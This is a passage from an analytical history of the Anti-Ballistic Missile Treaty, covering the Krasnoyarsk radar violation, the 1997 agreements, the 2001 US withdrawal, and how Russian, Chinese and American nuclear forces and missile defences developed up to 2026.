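Two Soviet participants in arms-control decisions, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, gave a more mundane explanation in their 1995 book *The Big Five*, which Krepon quotes. A legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had terrible weather for construction and no supporting infrastructure. After much internal debate, the defence minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose the easier inland site. Savel'yev and Detinov wrote that "the economic rationale proved the determining factor." Shevardnadze gave Baker the same reason in 1989.

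The physical evidence supports the former officials' claim that the violation was meant to save money, though they might well prefer to remember it that way. The receiver had the same dimensions as those at other Soviet early-warning sites. Podvig lists the wavelength of Daryal radars as 1.5 to 2 metres, at least 15 times that of the radars in the Moscow missile defence. Long-wavelength radars locate objects less precisely and suffer more from blackout, so they are poorly suited to directing interceptors. In *Soviet Military Power* (1986), republished by the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon itself wrote that the radar closed "the final gap" in Soviet early-warning coverage.

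CIA analysts disagreed about how well the radar would suit a missile defence. Michael Gordon reported in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) that Robert Gates, the agency's deputy director for intelligence, had told Congress that such radars were "potentially quite vulnerable" to attack and might suffer from blackout. Vulnerability is weaker evidence of the radar's purpose than wavelength because, as Krepon notes, an attacker could quickly destroy any of these large installations, including the ones meant to direct interceptors.

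Cost can also explain the lost six minutes, if Soviet planners accepted a worse radar to build it somewhere convenient. They may not have thought the gap very dangerous. Podvig points out that among American missiles, only Trident C-4s on submarines in the Pacific could exploit it. These could not destroy hardened targets such as missile silos, so they were unlikely to be used in a disarming first strike. After the treaty ended, Russia built another early-warning radar near Yeniseysk, which was almost complete by June 2014, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Voronezh-DM radar in Yeniseysk* (2014). It was still operating in 2026.

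The radar therefore seems much more likely to have been meant as a cheap early-warning station. That purpose does not excuse the violation. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* observed that two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the same job legally, and an American official complained in 1985 that "the ABM treaty has low priority to the Russians". A peaceful motive in 1979 also would not have bound later Soviet leaders. Lawrence Gershwin, a CIA expert on strategic weapons, told Congress that the radar could pass tracking data to other radars that directed interceptors, but cautioned that this did not mean Moscow intended to build a national defence. The treaty's drafters had made a radar's location the test of compliance so that neither government would have to guess the other's intentions.

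### Detecting a breach and ending it

The dates show how much longer it took to correct the violation than to find it.

| Step | Date | Time from discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet government approves the radar | September 1979 | Nearly 4 years before |
| Construction begins (estimate) | First half of 1981 | 2 to 2½ years before |
| American intelligence finds the site | July 1983 | — |
| Reagan's first report to Congress | January 1984 | 6 months |
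| Katayev concedes the violation privately | December 1986 | 3 years 5 months |
| Congressional delegation visits | September 1987 | 4 years 2 months |
| Shevardnadze promises to dismantle it | September 1989 | 6 years 2 months |
| Shevardnadze admits the violation publicly | October 1989 | 6 years 3 months |

Critics of arms control thought the case showed that verification had failed. Within weeks of the discovery, the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* cited the radar as evidence of cheating and complained that Washington was not protesting. Reagan's March 1987 report stressed that Soviet officials had been planning the violation while negotiating a new agreement on offensive weapons (Reagan Library, 1987). Colin Gray, who advised the administration on arms control, argued that the government had "no business" negotiating more treaties without a policy for dealing with cheating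 on the old ones.

Those who thought verification had worked could point out that satellites found the radar about four years before it could have been useful. Analysts in 1984 expected its exterior to be finished by 1986, and American officials expected it to start operating in 1987. A national defence would also have needed large numbers of interceptors and launchers, which the United States could watch for by satellite. The radar's position and direction were enough to show a violation without an inspection. The Soviet claim that the radar was for space tracking delayed an admission but persuaded few American experts.

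The breach did little military harm, because the radar never worked and the Soviet Union built no national defence around it. But the White House paper of 1988 noted that the completed construction had already reduced US warning of a Soviet breakout. The political damage was larger, because supporters of SDI used the violation to argue that the United States had to press ahead with its own defences. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* said this rationale vanished with Shevardnadze's admission.

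The critics had the stronger case on enforcement. If construction had stayed on schedule, the radar would have been running for about two years before Moscow agreed to destroy it. The Americans had known about it all that time but had found no military or legal response they were willing to use. They eventually succeeded by refusing to conclude a strategic weapons treaty that Gorbachev wanted, and a Soviet leader less interested in that treaty could have kept the radar.

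## Why the United States withdrew, 1993–2002

The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. Russia inherited most of the Soviet nuclear forces, but a deliberate Russian attack seemed unlikely. American supporters of missile defence turned their attention to North Korea, Iran and Iraq, none of which had yet tested an ICBM.

A missile defence that was nearly useless against a large arsenal could be valuable against a small one. Suppose a defence can stop 25 warheads. It would stop fewer than 2 per cent of 1,500 Russian warheads, but it might stop all of a North Korean force of ten. Article I of the treaty nevertheless prohibited a nationwide defence, whoever the attacker was. Russia still had reason to worry that the United States could use a shield to support a first strike, because a later president might build many more interceptors than North Korea's missiles required.

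### The 1997 agreements

The first dispute arose because the treaty did not define the line between ABM systems and defences against shorter-range missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia. American Patriot batteries had only a limited ability to stop them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. The United States wanted better defences, but the ranges of strategic and shorter-range missiles overlapped. In 1972 the parties had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic, because the submarine could approach the American coast.

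American and Russian officials negotiated over the dividing line for almost four years. They settled on limits for flight tests, which each country could observe from outside. In the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), signed in New York on 26 September, they agreed that a defence was legal if its tests stayed within three limits:

- the interceptor flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second
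- the target missile flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second
- the target missile had a range of no more than 3,500 kilometres

The limits on target speed and range are nearly equivalent, since a missile needs a speed of roughly 5 kilometres per second to travel 3,500 kilometres. An ICBM needs about 7 kilometres per second to travel 10,000 kilometres, so a defence tested only within these limits would be unproven against one.

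The governments agreed on the same target limits for faster interceptors and a ban on basing them in space. Beyond these rules, each government would judge for itself whether its faster systems complied with the treaty. Russia had wanted tighter limits, and its foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, indicated at the signing that the work was not over, according to the Arms Control Association's *SCC Parties Sign Agreements On Mulitlateralization, TMD Systems*.

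The negotiators also had to decide which states would succeed the Soviet Union as parties to the treaty. The former Soviet interceptor test range was now in Kazakhstan, and there were early-warning radars in Ukraine, Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan. If Russia had been the only successor, these sites would have broken the treaty's rules on location and transfer. A second agreement made Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joint successors and allowed one defended site among them.

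Some American critics had hoped that the treaty would lapse because it no longer had a second party. Thirteen Republican senators had told Clinton in 1995 that a "Cold War-era treaty" should not be the cornerstone of American security. Clinton disagreed, and in March 1997 he and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, called preserving the treaty "their common task" (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Russia-United States Joint Statement Concerning the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, 1997). But the Senate forced him to submit the succession agreement for its approval by attaching that condition to an unrelated treaty on conventional forces. He delayed submitting it until the Russian parliament had approved START II, which cut offensive nuclear forces. The parliament did so only in April 2000, and by then he was trying to amend the ABM Treaty.

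### The Rumsfeld Commission and the North Korean launch

On 15 July 1998 a nine-member commission created by Congress and led by former Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld warned that new missile threats were developing faster than American intelligence agencies had reported. The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary* (1998) estimated that a country with a good missile industry based on the Soviet Scud could first fly an ICBM within about five years of deciding to do so, or ten years in Iraq's case. The commission added that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years.

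The commissioners agreed unanimously about the threat but not about what to do, and Congress had not asked them to recommend a policy. One of them, Richard Garwin, had argued against the Sentinel system thirty years earlier. The commissioners also explained that a few inaccurate missiles could matter because a regional power might use them, without firing any, to discourage the United States from intervening in its neighbourhood.

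The Joint Chiefs of Staff were less worried. On 24 August their chairman, General Hugh Shelton, wrote to a senator that they remained confident of getting the necessary warning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies*. A week later North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong-1. It failed to put its small satellite into orbit, but the third stage surprised American intelligence and made the commission look prescient.

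Five years later Thielmann argued in *Rumsfeld Reprise?* that the commission had sounded a false alarm. By the summer of 2003 none of the new missile states had tested a missile with even half the range of an ICBM. A rocket that can lift a small satellite also falls far short of a nuclear missile, which must carry a heavier payload and a warhead able to survive re-entry. Thielmann noted that in 1999 the intelligence agencies began to date a threat from a missile's first flight test rather than from when a country could use it, which made the same programmes appear to threaten the United States sooner. The agencies also expected the total missile threat to fall by thousands of warheads because Russia was retiring so many, but readers could easily miss this.

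The commissioners had estimated that a programme would take five years after a decision to start it, so the lack of tests by 2003 does not refute them. North Korea had stopped testing long-range missiles during talks with the United States, and it eventually deployed ICBMs. Thielmann's criticism of their emphasis is stronger, because they wrote that North Korea and Iran were already pursuing the means to threaten American territory, which encouraged readers to assume that the five years had begun.

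In the spring of 1999, the Senate passed a missile-defence bill by 97 votes to 3 and the House passed its own by 317 to 105, according to the Heritage Foundation's *White House Steps Back from National Missile Defense*. The final law, the U.S. Congress' *National Missile Defense Act of 1999* (1999), made it American policy to deploy an effective defence against limited attack "as soon as is technologically possible" and to seek continued negotiated cuts in Russian forces. Clinton (1999), in *Statement on Signing the National Missile Defense Act of 1999*, insisted that nobody had yet decided to deploy a defence, and that his own decision would take account of progress in amending the treaty. Supporters and opponents of the treaty could both vote for the law because it did not resolve the conflict between deploying a defence and negotiating cuts.

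### Clinton's attempt to amend the treaty

In January 2000 American negotiators gave Russia a draft amendment to the treaty. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published it in April from a Russian copy, and the US government would not confirm or deny that it was genuine. The draft, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'*, kept the limit of 100 interceptors but changed their purpose and permitted locations.

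| | Treaty after 1974 | Clinton's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defence of the capital or one missile field | Limited defence of the whole country |
| Interceptors | 100 | 100, open to renegotiation from March 2001 |
| Location | Around the capital or a missile field | One area anywhere in the country |
| Early-warning radars | May not do the work of ABM radars | Existing ones may do so |
| Extra ABM radar away from the site | Banned | One allowed |
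| Sea, air, space and mobile land systems | Banned | Still banned |

American officials told Russia that the system could destroy 20 to 25 warheads at best, and only if the attacker used primitive countermeasures. That estimate implies four or five interceptors for each warhead. The officials also pointed out that Russia could still have 1,500 to 2,000 warheads under the cuts it was proposing. Even if an American first strike destroyed 90 percent of 1,500 warheads, about 150 would survive and at least 125 of those would get past the system. On these figures, the first phase could not have protected the United States from devastating retaliation.

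Boese (2000) reports in *Leaked Documents Detail U.S. ABM Strategy* that, as part of the American case, officials told Moscow it could always retaliate if it kept its forces on constant alert and launched them before American warheads arrived. This reassured Russia about deterrence by recommending a posture that increases the danger of accidental war. The Rumsfeld commissioners had already warned that Russia's ageing early-warning system could contribute to a mistaken launch in a crisis.

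Moscow also had reason to expect more than the first 100 interceptors. The Clinton administration planned 150 more, most of them at a second site, and told Russia that it expected to ask for further changes to the ABM Treaty. President Vladimir Putin warned that Russia would leave all its arms control treaties if the United States left this one.

Republican leaders objected that Clinton was asking for too little. In April, 25 Republican senators, including the majority leader, told him that one site could not protect the country and that his amendment would prevent promising work on sea-based systems, sensors in space and an airborne laser. Jesse Helms called any such agreement "dead-on-arrival" and told Russia that it would not bind the next administration. Twenty-five senators were nine short of the number needed to block a treaty, but Helms chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, which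 would consider it. Clinton was asking Russia to accept an American missile defense in return for a treaty that the Senate would probably reject.

Clinton announced on 1 September 2000 that he would not authorise deployment of a national missile defence, leaving the decision to his successor (*Remarks at Georgetown University*). One interception test had succeeded and two had failed, 16 of the 19 planned tests remained, and engineers had not tested the interceptor's booster rocket. He also wanted more time to persuade Russia and the European allies, whose territory would hold some of the radars. He thought the delay would matter little, because the system could not be ready before 2006 or 2007. Democrats in Congress welcomed the decision but stressed that they did not oppose missile defences, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton NMD Decision Welcomed Abroad, Reactions at Home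 Are Mixed*.

### The notice of 13 December 2001

President George W. Bush's diplomats sent the formal notice to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Article XV required the notice to describe the "extraordinary events" behind the withdrawal. The text, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited the states and other groups that had acquired or were seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the spread of long-range missiles. It stated that the United States had to develop, test and deploy ABM systems to protect its territory, its forces abroad and its allies.

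In his public remarks Bush added that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that the old hostility had ended with it. He argued that the 11 September attacks had shown that the greatest threats now came from terrorists and "rogue states". He also argued that the treaty prevented the United States from developing effective defences against their missiles.

The September 11 attacks were weak evidence for missile defence, since the hijackers had used airliners. Senator Joseph Biden objected that an ICBM was the least likely threat, because it came with a "return address" and the country that launched it would expect to be annihilated. According to the Acronym Institute, he also predicted that withdrawal would lead China to build a considerably larger arsenal. Bush's supporters could answer that the United States had reason to want missile defence as well, because deterrence might fail if a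 hostile government was collapsing or desperate. Clinton had raised both possibilities at Georgetown, along with the danger that such a government would use its missiles to stop the United States from helping an ally.

Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but did not carry out his earlier threat. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), he said that it did not threaten Russia's security because Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences. The White House welcomed this judgement in its *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001). Putin had refused repeated American proposals to leave the treaty jointly, and he now wanted a formal agreement cutting each side to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. A few days later, workers broke ground in Alaska for a missile-defence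 test site that the treaty had prohibited, according to Atomic Archive.

### Would a North Dakota site have been enough?

Acton (2021), in *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, argued that the United States gained nothing by leaving the treaty. The treaty allowed it to put 100 interceptors around its missile silos in North Dakota. Instead, it deployed 44 in Alaska and California, which Acton thought were about as effective, or ineffective, as those in North Dakota would have been.

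Acton blamed physics, engineering and budgets for the poor performance. The interceptors had hit their targets in 11 of 19 tests. At that rate, four shots would all miss only about 3 per cent of the time if their failures were independent, but a decoy that fools one interceptor may well fool the next three. No test up to 2021 appeared to have included realistic decoys, and none had involved two ICBMs at once or a target as fast as a North Korean missile bound for the US mainland.

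The best reply begins with the fact that Alaska was a much better location for interceptors than North Dakota. The Clinton administration wanted to protect all 50 states (White House, *National Missile Defense*, 2000), and the Rumsfeld commissioners expected the first North Korean long-range missile to be able to reach Alaska and the western end of Hawaii. Honolulu is about 7,400 kilometres from North Korea and about 6,100 from North Dakota, so an interceptor launched from North Dakota would have had to travel almost as far as the missile, after a later start.

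Under the treaty, a site in North Dakota would also have had to remain a local defence. The United States could not have used its early-warning radars to direct the interceptors, or put another ABM radar nearer the threat. In the Federation of American Scientists' *NMD Protocol*, American negotiators acknowledged that their plan breached the treaty, although it involved only 100 interceptors at one site. The legal problem was therefore mainly the plan's purpose, location and radars.

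The treaty also restricted what engineers could try. If a ground-based system could not tell warheads from decoys, interceptors on ships, aircraft or satellites might instead attack missiles soon after launch, before they released decoys. Article V banned even testing ABM systems based at sea, in the air or in space. Bush could reasonably say that the treaty blocked this work, and that nobody could learn whether the approach would succeed without testing it.

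This reply is stronger against Acton's legal argument than against his practical one. The treaty did prevent the United States from pursuing the defence Bush wanted, but by 2021 withdrawal had produced only a small ground-based system of doubtful reliability. Clinton's draft would have permitted 100 interceptors in Alaska, more than twice the number later deployed in Alaska and California combined. If Russia and the Senate had accepted it, a treaty amended along those lines could have allowed most of what the United States built to protect its territory.

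### Why the treaty lost its support

The new threat explains the Senate's near-unanimous vote for missile defence in 1999 better than it explains the withdrawal, because many Democrats accepted the threat and still wanted to keep the treaty. The thirteen Republican senators had attacked the treaty three years before the Rumsfeld Commission reported, so North Korea's rocket gave them a much better argument for a position they already held.

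Missile defense technology had improved since Safeguard, whose interceptors needed nuclear warheads. The new interceptors could destroy a warhead by colliding with it. But in 2000 Clinton decided that the test results did not justify deployment. Bush's decision to withdraw reflected more what he hoped further testing would produce than what engineers had already shown.

The United States could withdraw at little immediate risk because Russia was weak. Russia was retiring old missiles and could not afford to replace them on schedule, and Putin wanted good relations with Washington. He had little to gain by abandoning treaties that also limited American forces. His calm response in 2001 supported Bush's claim that leaving would do no harm, but in 2018 he presented new nuclear weapons as an answer to the treaty's end.

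The loss of domestic support seems to have been the most important cause. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that the treaty ended because people who had valued it as a source of American advantage turned against it. In 1972 the Pentagon had accepted strict limits because Congress would not pay for a large missile defence. By the late 1990s Congress was demanding one, and many conservatives believed that the technology was ready for serious testing and that the treaty had served its purpose.

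Clinton and Bush made their decisions 15 months apart, with much the same evidence about North Korea, the interceptors and Russia. The intervening attacks of 11 September probably made withdrawal easier to defend, but the two presidents also already held different views of the treaty. Clinton regarded it as a key part of American security and wanted to adapt it, while Bush saw it as a relic of the Cold War. Russian consent to the draft of January 2000 might have delayed the withdrawal, but it would not have satisfied the senators who wanted defences at sea, in the air and in space.

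## Offensive nuclear forces with and without the treaty, 1972–2026

Between 1972 and 1989, while the treaty was in force, the Soviet Union more than quadrupled its strategic warheads (those for long-range missiles and bombers). After the treaty ended in 2002, the United States and Russia kept cutting their arsenals for more than a decade. Warhead totals alone seem to contradict the claim in the treaty's preamble that limits on missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms, but those totals also depended on technology, money and politics.

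The table's Soviet and Russian figures up to 1996 come from *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997). The American figures up to 2002 come from *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. The Russian figure for about 2006 comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Reassert Russian Might, Sort Of*. The last row comes from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), an estimate that is kept up to date.

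| | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 14,680 | 2,550 |
| Late 1980s | 14,955 (1987) | 11,540 (1989) |
| 2002 | 8,634 | Between about 7,250 (1996) and 3,500 (about 2006) |
| Early 2026 | 1,670 | 1,796 |

The two columns are only roughly comparable because the first three American figures cover the whole strategic stockpile, while the others cover only warheads assigned to operational forces. (The 1972 figure is the sum of the council's entries for missiles and bombers, because its printed total contains an error.) The difference in method exaggerates both the American lead in 1972 and the American cuts since 2002. In 1989 the council estimated that each country had some 13,000 warheads and bombs on long-range weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reported Phasing Out Older Warheads*. The entire American stockpile, including short-range weapons,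 fell from 10,455 warheads in 2002 to about 3,700 in early 2026.

### More warheads on the same missiles

In the Interim Agreement, the treaty's companion, both countries promised not to build new ICBM silos, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. This was a real restraint on the Soviet Union, which, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, had been adding about 200 ICBMs a year. But neither agreement limited the number of warheads on each missile.

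The first American ICBMs with MIRVs went on alert in August 1970, almost two years before the treaty. By 1975 American ICBMs carried about 2,250 warheads, twice as many as in 1969, although the number of missiles had not grown. The Soviet Union first deployed MIRVs in 1974. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) uses Soviet archives to show that the Soviet ICBM force stayed at around 1,400 missiles but was soon gaining about 500 warheads a year. By 1978–79 almost 500 of those missiles carried a total of more than 3,000 warheads.

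American planners had wanted MIRVs partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The treaty largely removed that reason, but a missile with several warheads could also attack several silos. In the late 1970s Americans often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of their ICBMs by firing only 210 of its own. With ten warheads each, those missiles could aim two warheads at nearly every American ICBM. The same attack with single-warhead missiles would have required about 2,100 of them, far more than the Soviet Union had. MIRVs therefore gave an attacker the advantage that the treaty's supporters had feared would come from missile defences.

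Podvig found that Soviet missiles threatened American silos less than American analysts believed. After a fierce internal debate, Soviet leaders had chosen multiple-warhead missiles in hardened silos so that they could retaliate after an attack. American intelligence estimated that the missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets, but Soviet tests showed 350 to 400 metres. In 1991 the Soviet force barely reached the silo-destroying ability that American analysts had reported a decade earlier. By then the United States had responded with the ten-warhead MX ICBM, a more accurate submarine missile and eventually SDI, which nearly broke the treaty.

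Supporters of the treaty can argue that the build-up would have been worse without it. McNamara had expected the Soviet Union to answer an American missile defence with hundreds of extra missiles. Some American projections in the 1970s were as high as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but the whole Soviet strategic force had just under 10,000 warheads in 1985. The shortfall does not prove that the treaty worked, since the projections may have been too high. But two countries already racing to add warheads would plausibly have added more if each had also needed to get past a national missile defence.

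### Why the deep cuts came later

START I, signed in 1991, was the first agreement to limit deployed strategic warheads directly, at 6,000 on each side. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the number of nuclear weapons worldwide peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, and that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s. The Cold War was ending, and the Soviet economy could not support forces of that size. Soviet military spending had reached 15 per cent of GDP in the 1980s, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Arms control, total warhead numbers, defence expenditure* (2021).

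The United States made some of the fastest cuts without waiting for a treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the country would take its 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, and the Air Force finished doing so the next day. The American stockpile of short-range nuclear weapons fell by more than half in 1992 alone. Better political relations explain this speed much more easily than the ABM Treaty's limit on missile defences, which was by then almost twenty years old.

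Russia made further cuts conditional on the ABM Treaty. A government that gives up warheads needs to know that the remaining ones will get through the other side's defences. START II, signed in 1993, would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed warheads and banned MIRVs on ICBMs. The Russian parliament approved it in April 2000 on the condition that the United States keep the ABM Treaty and approve the 1997 agreements on shorter-range defences. The US Senate never approved those agreements. On 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

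The loss of START II was the most direct consequence of the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, but START II was already in trouble. The Russian parliament had delayed it for years, partly in protest at NATO's expansion and American military action in Iraq and Kosovo. Its loss still had a lasting effect. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 324 nuclear-armed ICBMs able to carry up to 1,092 warheads. Under START II, each of these missiles could have carried only one. The United States retired its MX missiles by September 2005 even without START II.

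Russia and the United States had signed the Moscow Treaty on 24 May 2002, three weeks before the withdrawal. It limited each to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. The limit took effect and expired on the same day, 31 December 2012, as the Arms Control Association points out, and neither country had to destroy a warhead or a launcher. But both did reduce their deployed forces. The New START treaty of 2010 limited each to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. For about a decade, the end of the ABM Treaty did not set off a race in numbers.

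### What the United States built

The homeland defence that the United States built was small, and its 44 interceptors have a mixed test record. Acton counted 11 hits in 19 tests. Janes reported a later hit, on 11 December 2023, against an intermediate-range missile dropped from a cargo aircraft, bringing the total to 12 in 20.

The tests were also easier than a real attack. The crews knew in advance when and how the target would arrive, and the only night test, with no sunlight on the target, failed, as Acton notes. The first test against a target with the range of an ICBM was in 2017, according to Defense Daily's *MDA Successfully Conducts First Test of GBI Against ICBM-Style Target*. Engineers had begun flight-testing the interceptors twenty years earlier.

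The withdrawal also allowed work on defences that Article V had banned. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* says the Navy's ship-based Aegis system has a limited ability to defend the United States, though over a much smaller area than the land-based interceptors can cover. Acton's comparison with a legal site in North Dakota leaves out this gain.

If crews fire four interceptors at each incoming warhead, 44 interceptors are enough for 11 warheads. They might stop a very small North Korean attack but would make almost no difference against Russia, even after an American first strike.

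### The weapons Putin presented in 2018

In 2018 Putin unveiled several new ways to deliver nuclear weapons and described them as a response to the end of the ABM Treaty. They included Avangard, a glider launched on an ICBM that flies through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound; Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile; and a nuclear-powered torpedo. American homeland interceptors hit warheads in space, so all three would avoid them.

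Acton thinks history appears to support Putin's explanation, because Russia first tested the glider in about 2004, two years after the withdrawal took effect. But two years is a short time to develop such a weapon, so Russian engineers had probably started earlier, perhaps as a hedge against the American missile defence that Congress had been demanding since the 1990s. The early test fits a Russian fear of missile defences better than it fits a reaction to the withdrawal itself.

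Russia's choice of weapons is better evidence of that fear than its number of warheads. A country facing no defences has little need for a nuclear-powered torpedo, since an ordinary missile would reach the target sooner. Russia has put much effort into these projects for modest results. Kristensen and colleagues report that only a small number of old missiles carry Avangard. Burevestnik failed nearly a dozen tests, and an attempt to recover one from the sea killed five scientists and two soldiers.

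Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia's nuclear programme is meant to match the United States, maintain national prestige and compensate for weaker conventional forces, as well as guard against future American defences. Sarmat, Russia's new heavy ICBM, reflects a mix of these motives. It can apparently fly over the South Pole, avoiding defences that face north. But it replaces missiles first deployed in 1988 that Russia would have had to retire anyway, and the analysts suspect its very long range has more to do with publicity than military need. Russia had planned to introduce Sarmat in 2018. The missile flew successfully in April 2022, failed in a 2024 test that badly damaged the silo, and flew successfully again on 12 May 2026.

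### China's build-up

China was never a party to the treaty but benefited from its limit on American defences. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the "low-200s" in 2020. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) now puts it at about 620 warheads, and China has built three large fields of missile silos. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, apparently by extending the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. Earlier American forecasts were too high. The Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it would have more than 460 by 2020.

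Missile defences are a more serious problem for China than for Russia because its arsenal is smaller. Suppose that an American first strike destroyed nine-tenths of China's force and that 44 interceptors stopped 11 of the remaining warheads:

| | Warheads | Survive the first strike | Get past the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2020 | 210 | 21 | 10 |
| China, 2026 | 620 | 62 | 51 |

The defence would have halved China's retaliation in 2020 but would stop less than a fifth of it now. China stores nearly all of its warheads separately from their missiles, so fewer might survive than the table assumes, but the interceptors would probably also perform worse than it assumes. A cautious Chinese planner could reasonably have concluded in 2020 that China's arsenal was too small.

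Zhao writes in *Managing the Impact of Missile Defense on U.S.-China Strategic Stability* that most Chinese nuclear experts fear a much better American missile defense system in the future, even though some understand that the current one poses no serious threat. He rejects the view of some American analysts that this fear is insincere. Chinese experts often cited President Donald Trump's 2019 statement that the United States aimed to destroy any missile launched against it "anywhere, anytime, anyplace". The statement contradicted official U.S. policy, which was to rely on deterrence against China and Russia.

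But Zhao also concludes that China has not shown a clear and convincing link between American defences and its build-up. Chinese planners worry about American conventional, nuclear and cyber weapons that could destroy missiles before launch. Some of them believe, wrongly in his view, that the United States is putting conventional warheads on ICBMs. Some American analysts suspect that Beijing mainly wants higher international status or a larger role for nuclear weapons. China can also afford a bigger arsenal now than it could in 2002.

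Zhao has since given a more political explanation, summarised in Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*. He says Beijing came to believe that its apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and wanted to make the United States less confident of its dominance. He adds that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know their government's nuclear strategy. If so, the sincere fears of Chinese experts are weak evidence of why the top leaders ordered the new silos.

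Timing also weakens the case that the withdrawal caused China's build-up, because China's stockpile was still in the low 200s eighteen years later. American defences may have been a necessary part of the cause, but deteriorating relations and greater wealth better explain the timing. Here too, the design of some weapons is better evidence of the influence of missile defences than the size of the stockpile. In the summer of 2021 China twice tested a system that sends a hypersonic glider into orbit before releasing it. The expense would be hard to justify if China were unconcerned about missile defences.

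### Golden Dome and the end of New START

In January 2025 Trump ordered plans for a national defence, later named Golden Dome, against missile attacks from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". This went far beyond the limited shield that Clinton and George W. Bush had described to Moscow. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that carrying out the order in full would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, put the cost of his own design at $185 billion over ten years.

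Guetlein set out narrower aims in September 2026. By 2028 the Pentagon would link existing systems to stop an attack from a rogue state or a surprise strike on American leaders. By 2035 it would add newer technology, possibly including lasers. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027, 25 years after Bush left the treaty partly to test such systems.

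Funding for Golden Dome is uncertain. In November 2026 Senate appropriators slashed Trump's $17 billion request in a draft bill (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The Republican-led committee complained that the administration was relying too much on a special budget procedure. The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was continuing with money Congress had already provided (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

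Golden Dome cannot have caused the Russian and Chinese programmes of the previous decade, but it makes their planners' old fear of American missile defences look more reasonable. American officials had told them for twenty years that these defences were not aimed at large arsenals, but the president who ordered Golden Dome intended it to counter them.

New START expired in early February 2026. Putin had suspended Russia's participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and stopped supplying data on its forces. In September 2025 he offered to keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States refused, and a senior American official called New START a "bad deal". Russia has indicated that it will stay within the limits for now. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that it could raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent by loading stored warheads. Loading the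 bombers would take hours or days, the submarines months and the ICBMs several years.

Missile defence played only a part in this breakdown. Peters (2026), writing for the Heritage Foundation in *America's Strategic Deterrent*, blames China's refusal to discuss arms control and Russia's abandonment of its treaties. Russia's record supports some of this, since it has attacked Ukraine with a cruise missile that the Obama administration said Moscow had developed in violation of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But Washington turned down the offer to keep New START's limits.

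### The forecasts of 2000 and 2001

Some forecasts looked wrong for years before events caught up with them.

| Forecast | By about 2012 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, 2000: if the United States leaves, Russia will leave all its arms control treaties | It left START II but signed two new treaties | It had suspended New START and revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban |
| Bush, 2001: the United States will be free to develop effective defences against rogue states | A small system with a mixed test record | 44 interceptors, no realistic tests against several ICBMs, and space weapons not yet flown |
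| Putin, 2001: the withdrawal does not threaten Russia's security | Cuts in warheads continued | Putin had presented new weapons as his answer to it |
| Biden, 2001: China will build a considerably larger arsenal | No large increase | About three times its 2020 total |

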